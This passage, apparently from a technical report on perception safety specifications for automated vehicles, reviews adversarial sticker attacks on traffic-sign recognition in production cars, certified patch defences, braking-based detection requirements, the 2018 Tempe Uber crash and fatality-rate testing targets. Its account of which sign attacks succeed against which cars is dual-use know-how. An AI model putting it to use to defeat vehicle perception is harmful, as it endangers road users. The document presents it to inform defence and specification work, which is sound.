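A specification should therefore state the sticker's size in centimetres and calculate its size in pixels from the distance. With that camera and a frame 1,920 pixels wide, the 12-centimetre sticker is about 20 pixels wide at 10 metres and 5 at 40 metres. It looks narrower from the side. Blur spreads its edges over neighbouring pixels, so the square in the input set needs a small margin. The requirement for the shuttle would be that, for every clean image of a stop sign 10 to 40 metres away, at any angle from which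 the shuttle can approach, and for every patch of the corresponding size on the sign, the detector reports a stop sign.

This set is somewhat larger than a real attacker's options. It allows colours that no printer can produce and a different pattern in every frame, whereas a real sticker's pattern stays the same as the vehicle approaches.

### Attacks on production cars

Researchers had tested most published sign attacks only on research models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three of these attacks on four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The cars use cameras to recognise signs, which they display to a human driver. Two recognise stop signs and three recognise 25 mph signs, making five combinations of car and sign.

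All three attacks use stickers meant to stop the car from recognising a sign. Because the cars' software is secret, the researchers developed the sticker patterns on two public detectors. Three attacks, two detectors and five combinations of car and sign gave 30 tests, each with three runs. The researchers drove at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park in afternoon sun, starting about 50 metres from the sign. Without stickers, the cars recognised the signs in every run.

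In 28 of the 30 tests, the attack never worked. In the other two, both of which targeted the same car's stop-sign recognition, it worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, where the attacks had to transfer from one model to another.

Results from research models therefore overstated the risk for most of these cars but understated it for one. The attack with the highest published transfer rate (89.8%) failed on every car, while the attack with the lowest (18.9%) succeeded every time in one of the tests. The car that missed the altered stop sign read the altered speed-limit signs correctly, so a result for one sign does not show how the same car will read another.

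Three runs are few, because an attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing all three. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this figure counts all the cars sold by five brands, and for four of those brands they tested one model each.

### What sign memory changes

To explain the low success rate, Wang and colleagues looked at how the cars store signs in memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still registered the sign and cleared it only after passing that place.

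With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed during the whole approach, because one brief detection is enough for the car to store it. An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once. If the approach has m stretches, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and the attack works in stretch j with probability fⱼ, the chances of success are:

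- hiding a sign: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ
- making a false sign appear: 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₘ)

If an attack has a one-half chance of working in each of five stretches, hiding a sign succeeds 3% of the time and a false sign appears 97% of the time.

Wang and colleagues applied these formulas to measurements on research models. For three hiding attacks with full access to the network, the average success rates over all distances were 57%, 87% and 48%. With memory included, they fell to 7%, 45% and 5%. An attack from one of the original papers that makes false signs appear had a calculated success rate of 88%. The researchers did not test false signs on the cars, so the study does not show how the cars would respond to them.

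Memory does not fully explain the results on the cars either. The car that missed the stop sign has a memory for stop signs, and all six attacks on the one car without a memory failed.

The low test speed may also have made hiding harder. At 5 mph a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres to a sign, but at 25 mph it takes less than 3. If a sign can enter memory in one second and the attack has a 90% chance of working in each second, the formula gives a success rate of about 24% at 5 mph and 75% at 25 mph. This calculation assumes the seconds are independent, which they probably are not, but the 6.67% could well be too low for normal driving.

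If a vehicle remembers signs, the input set should cover the whole approach to a sign rather than a single image, and the output property should apply to the sign in memory when the vehicle has to act on it.

### Proving an answer by masking

PatchCleanser, the defence that Xiang and colleagues designed, uses masks to remove the patch without knowing where it is. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied it to German traffic signs. For images of 32 by 32 pixels and a patch of 5 by 5, they used 36 square masks, each 9 pixels wide, placed every 5 pixels in a 6 by 6 grid. Wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely. The defence works like this:

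1. Cover the image with each mask in turn and run the classifier on all 36 versions. If the answers agree, return that answer.
2. If they disagree, take each version whose answer differs from the majority and add every mask in turn as a second mask. If the answer never changes, return it.
3. If no minority answer passes this check, return the majority answer.

To certify a sign, engineers take a clean image of it and run the classifier with each of 36 masks and each of the 630 pairs of masks, 666 versions in all. If the classifier labels every version correctly, no patch of the assumed size can change the defence's answer.

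This holds because some mask M covers the patch. An image with M on it is the same with or without the patch, so it gets the correct label and keeps it under any second mask. A masked image that gets a wrong label can't pass step 2, because adding M removes the patch and restores the correct label. So step 2 returns the correct label if it is in the minority, and step 3 returns it if it is in the majority.

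These 666 runs replace a search through 10^183 images. They require no bound propagation and work with a classifier of any size. But on the road, the shuttle would have to run the classifier 36 times for every image, and up to 666 times when the answers differ. At 30 images a second, that is about 1,100 to 20,000 runs a second.

### How many images can be certified

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass this check. It is a lower limit on accuracy under any attack in the input set. The table shows results for patches placed anywhere on the image.

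| Test images | Patch size | Defence | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2% | PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet | 2% | CertMask | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| German signs | 2.4% | PatchCleanser, normal training | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| German signs | 2.4% | PatchCleanser, training with masks | 93.7% | 60.0% |

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of masks, with six masks covering each possible patch, and returns a class that exactly six masked versions of the image agree on. Its theorems prove that the masks cover the patch, but not that this vote finds the correct class. If a patch makes a wrong class appear six times as well, the rule does not determine which class to return. The 75.5% that the paper claims is therefore not an established guarantee.

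Certified accuracy on traffic signs dropped to 4.8% because a mask over the centre of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, making 30, 50 and 80 look alike. With a smaller network, one mask at the edge caused errors on about 3% of the images, but one over the centre caused errors on 50% to 59%. None of the 651 speed-limit images passed. Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on masked images to teach them to use whatever remained visible, and certified accuracy rose to 60.0%. The study used 2,000 test images, one training run for each setting and only digital patches.

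Training can't remove this difficulty altogether. If a patch is large enough to replace the digit that distinguishes 30 from 80, no classifier can recover the right answer from the image.

Even the 60% comes from test images, not signs on the road. Certification starts from an unaltered image with a known label, and Xiang and colleagues say they do not aim to guarantee individual images in the wild. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that once a sticker fools the underlying classifier, the masked versions can't all agree with the unmasked image, so the check fails. The defence may still return the correct label, but without a certificate. The method in *MRCert* can certify some of these altered images, and reaches 35.1% on ImageNet for a patch size of 16 pixels.

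All these figures assume a single patch, which *PatchCURE* (2023) describes as the usual setting for comparing defences. The paper also explains that PatchCleanser can handle more patches by combining masks. For two patches, PatchCleanser would have to apply the 36 masks for German signs in every combination of up to four, which raises the number of masked versions from 666 to about 67,000.

### Patches and object detectors

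A car has to find a sign or a pedestrian before it can classify one. *DetectorGuard* (2021) reports the first provable defence of object detectors against patches that hide objects, with tests that include KITTI, a collection of driving images. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) removed the need to know the patch's size and shape in advance. Neither guarantee rules out false detections, which are easier to exploit when a car remembers signs it has detected.

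Verification benchmarks have also begun to include patches. Luo, Ma and Han (2023), in *Benchmarking Formal Verification for Autonomous Driving in the Wild*, proposed tests for object detection and for segmentation, which labels every pixel by what it shows. For detection they introduced a "patch-level disturbance", which they consider closer to real conditions than existing benchmarks. The contest's CCTSDB benchmark, in which only two numbers vary, appears to come from this proposal. If so, the two numbers may set the position of a patch with fixed content. A proof would then cover one pattern in every position, which is far more lenient than covering every pattern.

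### Do rare attacks deserve strict requirements?

One view is that the specification needn't cover deliberate attacks, or at least needn't set requirements for them as strict as those for weather. Rain is certain to come, whereas few people will put a computed pattern on a stop sign, and most of the patterns that Wang and colleagues tried had no effect. Vandals can also just remove the sign. Defending against these patterns makes the network misread more clean signs. The normally trained network that Saxena and colleagues used read 99.2% of clean signs correctly without the defence, but only 93.7% after training with masks and with the defence switched on. If the shuttle passes 40,000 stop signs a year and reads each from a single image, it would misread 2,200 more of them with the defence. Combining several images would reduce that number, but it would have to fall a long way before the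 defence looked worthwhile.

However, attacks can be repeated. Cars of the same model usually run the same software, so a sticker that works on one will probably work on the others. If 200 such cars pass the altered sign every day, one sticker creates 200 dangerous encounters a day until somebody removes it. An attacker can also buy or rent the car and try patterns until one succeeds. The average of 6.67% is then a poor measure of the risk, because the attacker will use one of the two combinations that worked every time.

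The second argument is stronger for cheap attacks that anyone could carry out, such as putting a sticker on a sign. The patch set also includes ordinary stickers, leaves and graffiti, which can appear without an attacker. The specification should therefore cover patches up to a stated size, as a separate requirement. Nobody knows reliably how often attacks happen, so a failure-rate target averaged over all driving would give them almost no weight.

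Other parts of the shuttle can help the classifier meet the requirement. Current defences leave about 40% of sign images uncertified, so the shuttle's makers could store the positions of the district's stop signs in a map and have the shuttle stop when either the map or the camera shows one. This would protect against attacks that hide or remove signs, but not against false signs.

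## Which perception errors must the specification forbid?

The output property determines which mistakes count as failures, but standard accuracy scores weight all mistakes equally. Suppose two detectors each face 1,000 objects. One misses ten parked cars 100 metres away, and the other misses ten children 15 metres ahead. Both have a recall (the share of real objects detected) of 99%, so both meet a specification that requires only 99% recall, even though a car using the second detector at 50 km/h would reach the children in about a second.

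Precision (the share of reported objects that exist) and the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) have the same weakness. None of these metrics accounts for what the vehicle does after an error, so a better output property has to be based on braking and steering.

### A detection distance from braking

Suppose a car is travelling at speed v when a child comes into view on the road ahead. The car covers vt metres during the delay t, while the computer processes the image and the brakes engage. It then slows at a constant rate a, which takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2. The system must therefore detect the child at a distance of at least

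D = vt + v²/(2a)

At 50 km/h, v is 13.9 metres a second, and the vehicle travels 6.9 metres during a half-second delay. The table shows the result for three assumed braking rates: hard braking on a dry road, hard braking on a wet road, and gentle braking.

| Braking rate (m/s²) | Distance needed (m) | Speed on reaching the child, if detected at 25 m |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (dry) | 23 | 0 (the car stops in time) |
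| 4 (wet) | 31 | 25 km/h |
| 2 (gentle) | 55 | 40 km/h |

A detector that first reports the child at 25 metres is good enough in the first case but not in the other two. Wet roads can be even more slippery. With the friction coefficient of 0.25 that Vassilev and colleagues used for wet asphalt, the car would need about 46 metres to stop.

If the planner slows the car to 44 km/h on the wet road, the car can stop within 25 metres by braking at 4 m/s², so its makers may not need a better detector. The specification should give the required detection distance as a function of speed and road surface, because a single distance would be too lenient in some conditions or needlessly strict in others.

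### Missed frames, position errors and false detections

A single detection at 25 metres is not enough if the system loses the child again or puts her in the wrong place. At ten frames a second, the car travels 1.4 metres between frames. On the dry road it has 2 metres to spare, so the system can miss one frame before the car starts to brake, but not two.

The specification needs a limit on consecutive missed frames, because a limit on the overall share of missed frames doesn't restrict how they are grouped. If a detector misses 10% of the frames in ten seconds, the misses may be spread out and harmless, or they may all fall in the same second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. If several separate gaps can also make the planner lose an object, the specification needs a second limit on the number of misses within a short period.

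How much a position error matters depends on the planner. If the planner brakes hard as soon as a child is detected in the road, reporting her at 27 metres when she is at 25 makes no difference. If it waits until the last safe moment, the same error uses up a 2-metre safety margin. Sideways errors can matter more, because an error of one metre can place a child who is in the road on the pavement. Errors that change from frame to frame also distort speed estimates. At 10 frames a second, a position that is wrong by 50 centimetres in one frame and correct in the next makes the calculated speed wrong by 5 metres a second.

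False detections are dangerous because the car may brake for nothing. Suppose another car follows one second behind at 50 km/h, a gap of 13.9 metres, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the car in front brakes to a stop for a phantom pedestrian and the follower brakes equally hard, the follower needs a gap of 20.8 metres to avoid a collision. A phantom that lasts one frame, or a tenth of a second, is much less dangerous, because braking at 6 m/s² for that long reduces the speed by only about 2 km/h. The specification should therefore limit how long a phantom may remain in the car's path.

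The limits on missed and false detections have to be set together. A common way to suppress false detections is to ignore an object until it has appeared in several frames. If the system waits for three frames in a row, it registers the real child 0.2 seconds later, when the car is 2.8 metres closer, and the detector that was good enough on the dry road fails.

### The Tempe crash of 2018

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the road as dry and lit by street lamps. The car's human operator was watching a video on her phone, according to Fortune (2019).

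The timeline below comes from press accounts of the investigation. Bus & Motorcoach News quotes the finding on the first detection, and IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* describes the changing classifications. Details of the last two seconds come from Streetsblog SF (2019) and *Blind Spot*, a newsletter article by DeepLearning.AI. The distances assume a steady 40 mph, the speed *Blind Spot* gives for 1.2 seconds before impact.

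| Seconds before impact | Distance (m) | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 100 | Detected an object |
| Next few seconds | – | Switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object" |
| 1.5 | 27 | Treated her as a stationary obstacle partly in its lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 21 | Found that it could neither stop in time nor swerve around her |
| 0.2 | 4 | Alerted the operator |

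With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², a car at 40 mph needs about 36 metres to stop, so it must start responding two seconds before impact. Uber's system had detected Herzberg long before that and, according to the NTSB, tracked her until the crash. It could have met a requirement to report an object at her position in every frame from 40 metres onwards, as well as the obstacle requirement that Salay and Czarnecki suggested as a substitute for pedestrian detection.

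The system failed to work out over time that she was walking into the car's path. *Blind Spot* explains that the system reset its tracking each time the classification changed. Suppose each measured position is accurate to within 30 centimetres, which would satisfy a fairly strict per-frame limit. The distance between two measured positions can then be wrong by 60 centimetres, which over a tenth of a second gives a speed error of up to 6 metres a second. That hides a walking speed of about 1.4 metres a second. Over two seconds, the error is at most 0.3 metres a second, and the movement is obvious. By discarding the earlier positions, the system lost the information it needed to detect that she was walking.

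The classification also affected the predicted path. When the system classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle, it treated her as travelling in the same direction as the car in the neighbouring lane, IEEE Spectrum reports. It could classify an object as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk. Streetsblog SF quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The nearest crosswalk was 360 feet (110 metres) away, and people had previously crossed where she did, according to Streetsblog USA. A specification limited to pedestrians at crosswalks would not have covered this case.

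The requirement that the system broke could read: for every person or object moving towards the car's path, the system must keep a continuous track and report its velocity to within 0.5 metres a second before the car is within stopping distance. The limit applies whatever class the system assigns, even if the class changes. This is stricter than the per-frame requirements but doesn't require the right label. If the system had classed Herzberg as an unknown object moving left to right at walking pace, the planner would have had enough information.

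Better perception in the last moments would not have been enough, because the planner did not brake hard. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision, and *Blind Spot* describes the car as slowing only gradually. If a planner never brakes harder than 2 m/s², the car needs 89 metres to stop from 40 mph. The system must then recognise the danger five seconds before impact, only 0.6 seconds after Uber's system first detected Herzberg. Engineers should calculate the detection distance from the braking the planner will actually use, rather than the maximum the brakes can deliver.

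Fortune reports that Uber told the NTSB its newer software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is plausible given the figures above, since braking at about 2.2 m/s² from that point would have stopped the car. But it is the company's own claim about a crash it had already studied.

### Perception contracts

In the braking example, one distance limit was enough because the planner only had to brake. Steering is more complicated because the same error can be harmless in one position and dangerous in another. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) derive the permitted errors from the controller, the part of the software that turns position estimates into steering commands.

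A perception contract starts from a controller that is safe when it knows the vehicle's true position. The proof that the controller is safe relies on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and remains true after every step. The contract is a condition on pairs of true and estimated positions. If a pair meets the contract and the invariant holds now, the invariant must still hold after the controller acts on the estimate. The vehicle stays safe as long as its perception meets the contract in every state it can reach and the mathematical model covers everything the real vehicle and road can do.

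Their main example is a small electric car in a simulator, driving at 2.5 to 3 metres a second in a lane 4 metres wide. A network called LaneNet estimates the distance d to the lane centre and the heading error ψ, the angle between the car and the lane. The controller sets the steering angle to

δ = ψ + arctan(0.45d / v)

up to a limit of 0.61 radians. The invariant uses V = √(d² + ψ²), which is small when the car is central and parallel to the lane. In its strict form, V must never increase.

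That turned out to be too strict. If the car is 5 centimetres to the right of the centre and the network places it 5 centimetres to the left, the car steers slightly the wrong way and V increases, although nothing dangerous has happened. Astorga and colleagues therefore let V vary freely below 1. Since the car starts at most 1.2 metres from the centre and 15 degrees off course, V cannot exceed about 1.23, which keeps the middle of the car at least 0.77 metres inside the lane edge.

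They learned the contracts from 24,144 simulated images with known positions, taken by day and at dawn on roads with two, four and six lanes. They divided the positions and headings into 40 regions and repeated two steps for each:

1. A learning program proposes a set of inequalities that accepts every harmless estimate LaneNet made in that region.
2. A solver looks for a pair that the inequalities accept but that breaks the invariant. If it finds one, the learning program has to exclude it and try again.

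One learned contract covers cars 0.6 to 1.2 metres to the left of the centre and pointing slightly back towards it. If a car is 1 metre to the left with a heading of 0.13 radians towards the centre, and LaneNet gets the heading right, the contract accepts a distance estimate of 3 metres but rejects one of 0.8 metres. The first error is ten times as large, but it only makes the car steer more firmly towards the centre, while the second makes it steer less. The controller's formula shows that the car would still move towards the centre after the second error, so the contract is stricter than necessary here.

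A single error limit for all positions, like the steering tolerance that Ghalan and colleagues derived from lane width, cannot make such distinctions. When Astorga and colleagues reran an earlier method with round error limits, it excluded about half of the harmless estimates in the regions where LaneNet also made dangerous ones, while the learned contracts included nearly all of them.

The method found a contract for each of the 40 regions when the speed varied and the inequalities used both true and estimated values. In 30 of them, every LaneNet estimate in the training data was harmless. The researchers then tested the contracts on 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds each. The contracts correctly separated harmless from dangerous estimates in 99.89% of cases in those 30 regions, but in only 88.57% of cases in the other ten. Because of rounding, the solver sometimes returned only false counterexamples,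 and the researchers then accepted the contract without a complete proof.

The contracts identify which of LaneNet's errors are dangerous, but engineers still have to find out whether it makes those errors on new images. These results do not show that the car is safe with LaneNet. Even some training images led the controller to steer the car off the road, typically when it was near the edge and facing outwards.

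*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a network verifier cannot check whether a network satisfies a contract, because the contract refers to the true position and the verifier receives only the image. A generator like the decoder that Serrano and colleagues trained partly solves this problem, since it produces each image from a known position. The lack of ground truth also makes a contract hard to monitor on the road, so Astorga and colleagues propose monitoring it on test tracks with extra position sensors.

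Such monitoring can reveal a danger before it has any effect. In one example, the car is in the right-hand lane of three and heading towards the middle one, but LaneNet detects only two lanes and places the car in the left one. At low speed the invariant still holds, so a monitor that checks only the car's movement would raise no alarm. The contract rejects the estimate because the same estimate would break the invariant at higher speed.

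Perception contracts depend more closely on the controller than the other methods here do. If engineers change the 0.45 in the steering formula or let the car drive at 50 km/h, they have to derive the contracts again. If they only retrain LaneNet, the old contracts still describe safe errors, although they may reject many harmless ones. Each contract covers one image at a time, and the controller has no memory. A production planner that predicts where pedestrians will walk needs a contract over sequences of images, which the researchers leave to future work.

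### Patterns of errors that lead to a crash

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) presents the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), which starts from sequences and was developed to connect vehicle-level claims with requirements for individual components. The paper cites a safety-case template by Bloomfield and colleagues that contains one claim about crashes per million miles and another that a detector recognises traffic lights in 87% of images, but does not show how the second claim affects the first.

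ISCaP links perception errors to crashes through hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern pairs a driving situation, such as waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, with the sequences of perception errors that could cause a crash in it. A sequence can be as simple as missing an object within 20 metres in at least 30% of frames. The probability of a crash through one pattern is the product of three probabilities: that the situation occurs, that the errors occur in it, and that a crash follows. Engineers can therefore use a limit on crashes to derive a limit on particular errors.

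The paper works through one pattern in detail, for a stopped car ahead. The vehicle drives at up to 40 km/h, about the speed of the shuttle in the earlier examples. Its lidar detector, PointPillars, processes ten frames a second, and a tracker drops an object only after nine missed frames in a row. The vehicle brakes at 2.01 m/s² in comfortable braking and at up to 2.86 m/s² in an emergency.

Salay and colleagues used braking calculations and simulation to find the shortest interruption in braking that makes a collision unavoidable. In the worst case, the vehicle loses track of the stopped car from 19.65 metres away and accelerates. After 0.48 seconds, or five frames, even emergency braking is too late. The tracker retains the car for nine missed frames before losing it, which brings the total to 14, so the pattern includes every approach with at least 14 missed frames. The missed frames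 need not be consecutive, so the limit is somewhat stricter than necessary. For example, the pattern includes approaches with two separate nine-frame gaps, which would be harmless.

The resulting measure for the detector is narrower than recall, because it counts only the frames in which PointPillars misses the car directly ahead. In KITTI recordings, PointPillars missed that car in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. To calculate the probability of 14 misses from these rates, the researchers assume that misses are independent, but they acknowledge that the detector may miss an unusual car in every frame.

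The limit of 14 also depends on the tracker. If the tracker dropped objects after three missed frames, the limit would fall to eight. The nine extra frames are available only if the tracker was already following the stopped car. The car might instead first come into view around a bend at 34.7 metres, the distance at which the vehicle should begin comfortable braking. Emergency braking takes 21.6 metres, which leaves 13.1 metres, and the vehicle covers that in less than 12 frames. By the paper's braking figures, 12 missed frames would then cause a crash, and the pattern does not include this case.

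Salay and colleagues also assume that once the system detects the car, it perceives everything else about it correctly, and that the rest of the automated vehicle works as designed. In Tempe, the system detected Herzberg but kept misjudging her class and path, so a pattern made only of missed detections would have recorded no error. ISCaP can include other errors, such as wrong positions or speeds, but only if someone thinks of them and writes the pattern.

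### Scores weighted by danger

Contracts and patterns require detailed knowledge of the vehicle. A simpler option is to keep an overall score for the detector but give dangerous errors more weight. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, December 2025) presents such a score, which combines object detection and lane detection and ranges from 0 (high risk of death) to 1 (safe).

For objects, the weight of a miss is its criticality multiplied by the severity of the crash it could cause. Criticality depends partly on T, the number of seconds until the two would collide:

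1 / (1 + e^(3(T − 2.5)))

This value is close to 1 when T is one second and close to 0 when T is four seconds. Statistical injury models estimate severity from the impact speed and, for pedestrians, age. The worst miss in a scene counts 16 times and the second worst four times, so that a large number of correct detections cannot hide one dangerous miss.

In the paper's main example, a car approaches a junction and its detector misses another car coming from the left. Over 28 frames, the object safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while F1 stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector finds most of the other objects. Across 159 crash scenarios with 4,995 frames, F1 averaged 0.974, while the object safety score averaged 0.697 and fell as low as 0.019. The detections came from a statistical model of a lidar sensor, so the figures show how the two scores respond to errors, not how often a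 real detector makes them.

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety score that the group first presented in 2020. The score predicts where each object will be while the car brakes and marks a missed object as critical if it comes closer than a calculated safety distance. In one KITTI scene, the researchers raised the speeds so that a collision would follow. The detector found five of the nine objects and reported no false ones, which gave it 100% precision and 56% recall. Its safety score was 0 because one of the missed objects was a cyclist in a critical position.

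This score can also change which detector looks better. On the KITTI recordings, Faster-RCNN beat YOLOv3 on mean average precision, a standard overall measure, by 0.64 to 0.51, but scored slightly lower on safety, at 0.46 to 0.48. The safety gap is too small to confidently prefer YOLOv3, but Faster-RCNN's large lead on the standard measure clearly did not carry over to safety.

Both scores replace the vehicle's actual planner with general assumptions about braking and movement. In Gamerdinger and colleagues' score, the formula uses 2.5 seconds at every speed. At 100 km/h on the wet road from the braking example, a car needs 110 metres to stop and covers that distance in four seconds. If it misses an obstacle at that point, it can no longer stop in time, but the formula gives a criticality of only 0.01. A second term, for how closely the car and the obstacle will pass, can raise the weight,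 so the final score may be less lenient.

Volk and colleagues' score has a similar problem on a simulated country road, where a detector called RRC found only 14% of the labelled objects but scored 0.79, or "very good". The researchers explain that a distant object, which the detectors hardly ever found, was irrelevant to safety. That is reasonable if the car stays in its lane, but a car that may overtake must detect objects much further away. If both cars are travelling at 80 km/h and overtaking takes eight seconds, an oncoming car about 360 metres away is too close.

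The object score in *EPSM* also has no term for false detections, so a detector that reports many nonexistent cars could still score very well. Volk and colleagues do penalize false detections, but they apply the same penalty whether the false detection is in the vehicle's lane or off the road.

Computing these scores requires no model of the planner, so developers can use them to compare detectors and to find dangerous frames in a large set of recordings. For the same reason, a score of 0.8 is a poor pass mark for a particular vehicle. The maker cannot tell from it whether the detector finds a child before the car needs to brake, or in how many frames it may miss the child before then.

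## How rare must failures be, and what evidence can show it?

No perception system will stay within its limits on missed frames and position errors in every encounter, so the specification must also state how often the system may exceed them. Engineers can derive this rate from how often human drivers kill and injure people.

The benchmark figures come from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) reports that Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2024 and 39,254 people died in crashes. The rates were 1.19 deaths and 74 people injured per 100 million miles. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the 2025 death rate at 1.10, or one death in about 91 million miles. *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a lower estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, but the first half of 2025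 also had a lower rate than the full year, so 1.10 is the better benchmark for now.

An average over all drivers is a lenient benchmark. About 30% of the deaths in 2024 occurred in crashes with a drunk driver. Excluding those deaths but keeping the same mileage gives a rate of 0.83. The average also includes fast roads, where crashes are more often fatal than on the 25 mph streets the shuttle uses.

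### Dividing the target

Suppose the shuttle's makers aim for one death per billion miles, about a tenth of the 2025 rate. At 25 mph, that is 25 deaths per billion hours. They could allow 10 of these from perception failures, 10 from planning failures and 5 from failures of hardware such as brakes and computers. Any division works if the parts add up to the target and each team can meet its share.

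To turn the perception share into a limit on errors, the makers can use the same product of three probabilities as Salay and colleagues. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the shuttle's path once every ten hours, and one in ten collisions at this speed is fatal. If p is the share of these encounters in which the detector misses the pedestrian for long enough to cause a collision, then

0.1 per hour × p × 0.1 = 10 per billion hours

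and p is one in a million. This uses up the whole perception share, so once the makers add cyclists, stop signs and phantom braking, the limit for pedestrians must be stricter.

Planning can exceed its share of the allowed failures even when perception is perfect. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planner of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulated traffic and gave it the true positions of all surrounding objects. The simulated vehicle crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. The simulator may count light contacts that nobody would report to the police, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

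Some crashes also can't be attributed to a single component. In Tempe, the tracker kept losing Herzberg's path and the planner would not brake hard. Separate limits for perception and planning can miss such a combination unless someone also analyses the two together.

### Why accuracy per frame is the wrong unit

A detector that misses an object in one frame out of 10,000 is 99.99% accurate. At ten frames a second it processes 36,000 frames an hour, so if there is always an object ahead, it misses 3.6 frames an hour. Missed frames are usually harmless when scattered but can be fatal when consecutive, and per-frame accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

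Long gaps are far more common when misses are correlated than when they are independent. In the example from Salay and colleagues, 14 missed frames were enough to cause a crash with a stopped car. If misses are independent, the chance of 14 in a row from any given frame is 10⁻⁵⁶. But if the detector has a 90% chance of missing the next frame after each miss, because the light and the object have hardly changed, misses come in runs of ten on average, with about one run every three hours. A quarter of those runs last at least 14 frames, so a dangerous gap occurs about every 11 hours.

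The target should therefore limit dangerous gaps in detection per encounter or per hour. Engineers can still use per-frame accuracy to compare two versions of a detector, but they cannot convert it into a crash rate without knowing how misses cluster.

### How far a vehicle must drive without failing

The most direct evidence would be to drive until the record shows that the target has been met. If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−λm). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, the makers need a distance that a vehicle with rate λ would have only a 5% chance of completing without a fatal crash:

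e^(−λm) = 0.05, so m = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the US research institute RAND, used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in this calculation and arrived at 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. The table applies the same formula to newer rates.

| Claim | Rate per 100 million miles | Miles without a single case |
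|---|---|---|
| No more injuries than human drivers (2024) | 74 | 4 million |
| No more deaths than human drivers (2025) | 1.10 | 272 million |
| One death per billion miles | 0.10 | 3 billion |

One death during testing would raise the required distance from 272 million miles to about 431 million. Showing that a vehicle is better than a benchmark requires even more driving, because even a good vehicle will have some crashes. Ghalan and colleagues cite a calculation that, on an interstate with one fatal accident per 662 million km, demonstrating an improvement would take about 6.62 billion km of test driving.

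These distances apply to the average over all conditions. If 1% of miles are driven in fog, showing that the vehicle is as safe as the average driver in fog takes 272 million miles in fog, or 27 billion miles in total. A fleet can collect enough evidence about injuries within months, but a low injury rate does not prove a low death rate, since fatal crashes may have different causes from the more common crashes that only injure people.

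### What a software update does to the evidence

The formula assumes that λ stays constant over the whole distance, but developers change the software every few weeks or months. Lambertenghi and colleagues' camera network failed in glare before retraining and coped with it afterward, and a later update could undo that improvement.

Suppose the fleet of 100 cars receives new software every six weeks. Each version then drives about 2.5 million miles. Even if no one dies, this shows only that the death rate is below about 120 per 100 million miles, which is more than 100 times the rate for human drivers.

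Discarding all earlier miles would be too strict, because most of a driving system usually stays the same from one version to the next. A change to the passenger display, for example, gives no reason to doubt earlier evidence about the brakes. Developers can also run the old and new versions on the same recordings and examine every case where they differ. But a recording cannot show what would have happened if the new version had steered differently, and there is no agreed formula for how much an old mile should count. Developers should therefore state how much they discount earlier miles and what their claim would be without them.

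### Testing each sensor separately

Redundancy seems to make these distances unnecessary. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed that if a vehicle has several sensing subsystems whose errors are nearly independent, developers can test each one separately and multiply the error rates. For a target of one dangerous error in a billion, they estimate that about 100,000 test examples would be enough, instead of about a billion.

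If a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters. By the rule above, establishing each sensor's rate would take 30,000 encounters without a failure, and establishing the pair's rate would take 300 million.

But if 1% of each sensor's misses come from a cause that blinds both sensors, the joint rate is 1% of one in 10,000, or one in a million. That is 100 times the independent rate and would use up the shuttle's whole limit for pedestrians. Adding a radar that the same cause blinds would not lower that rate.

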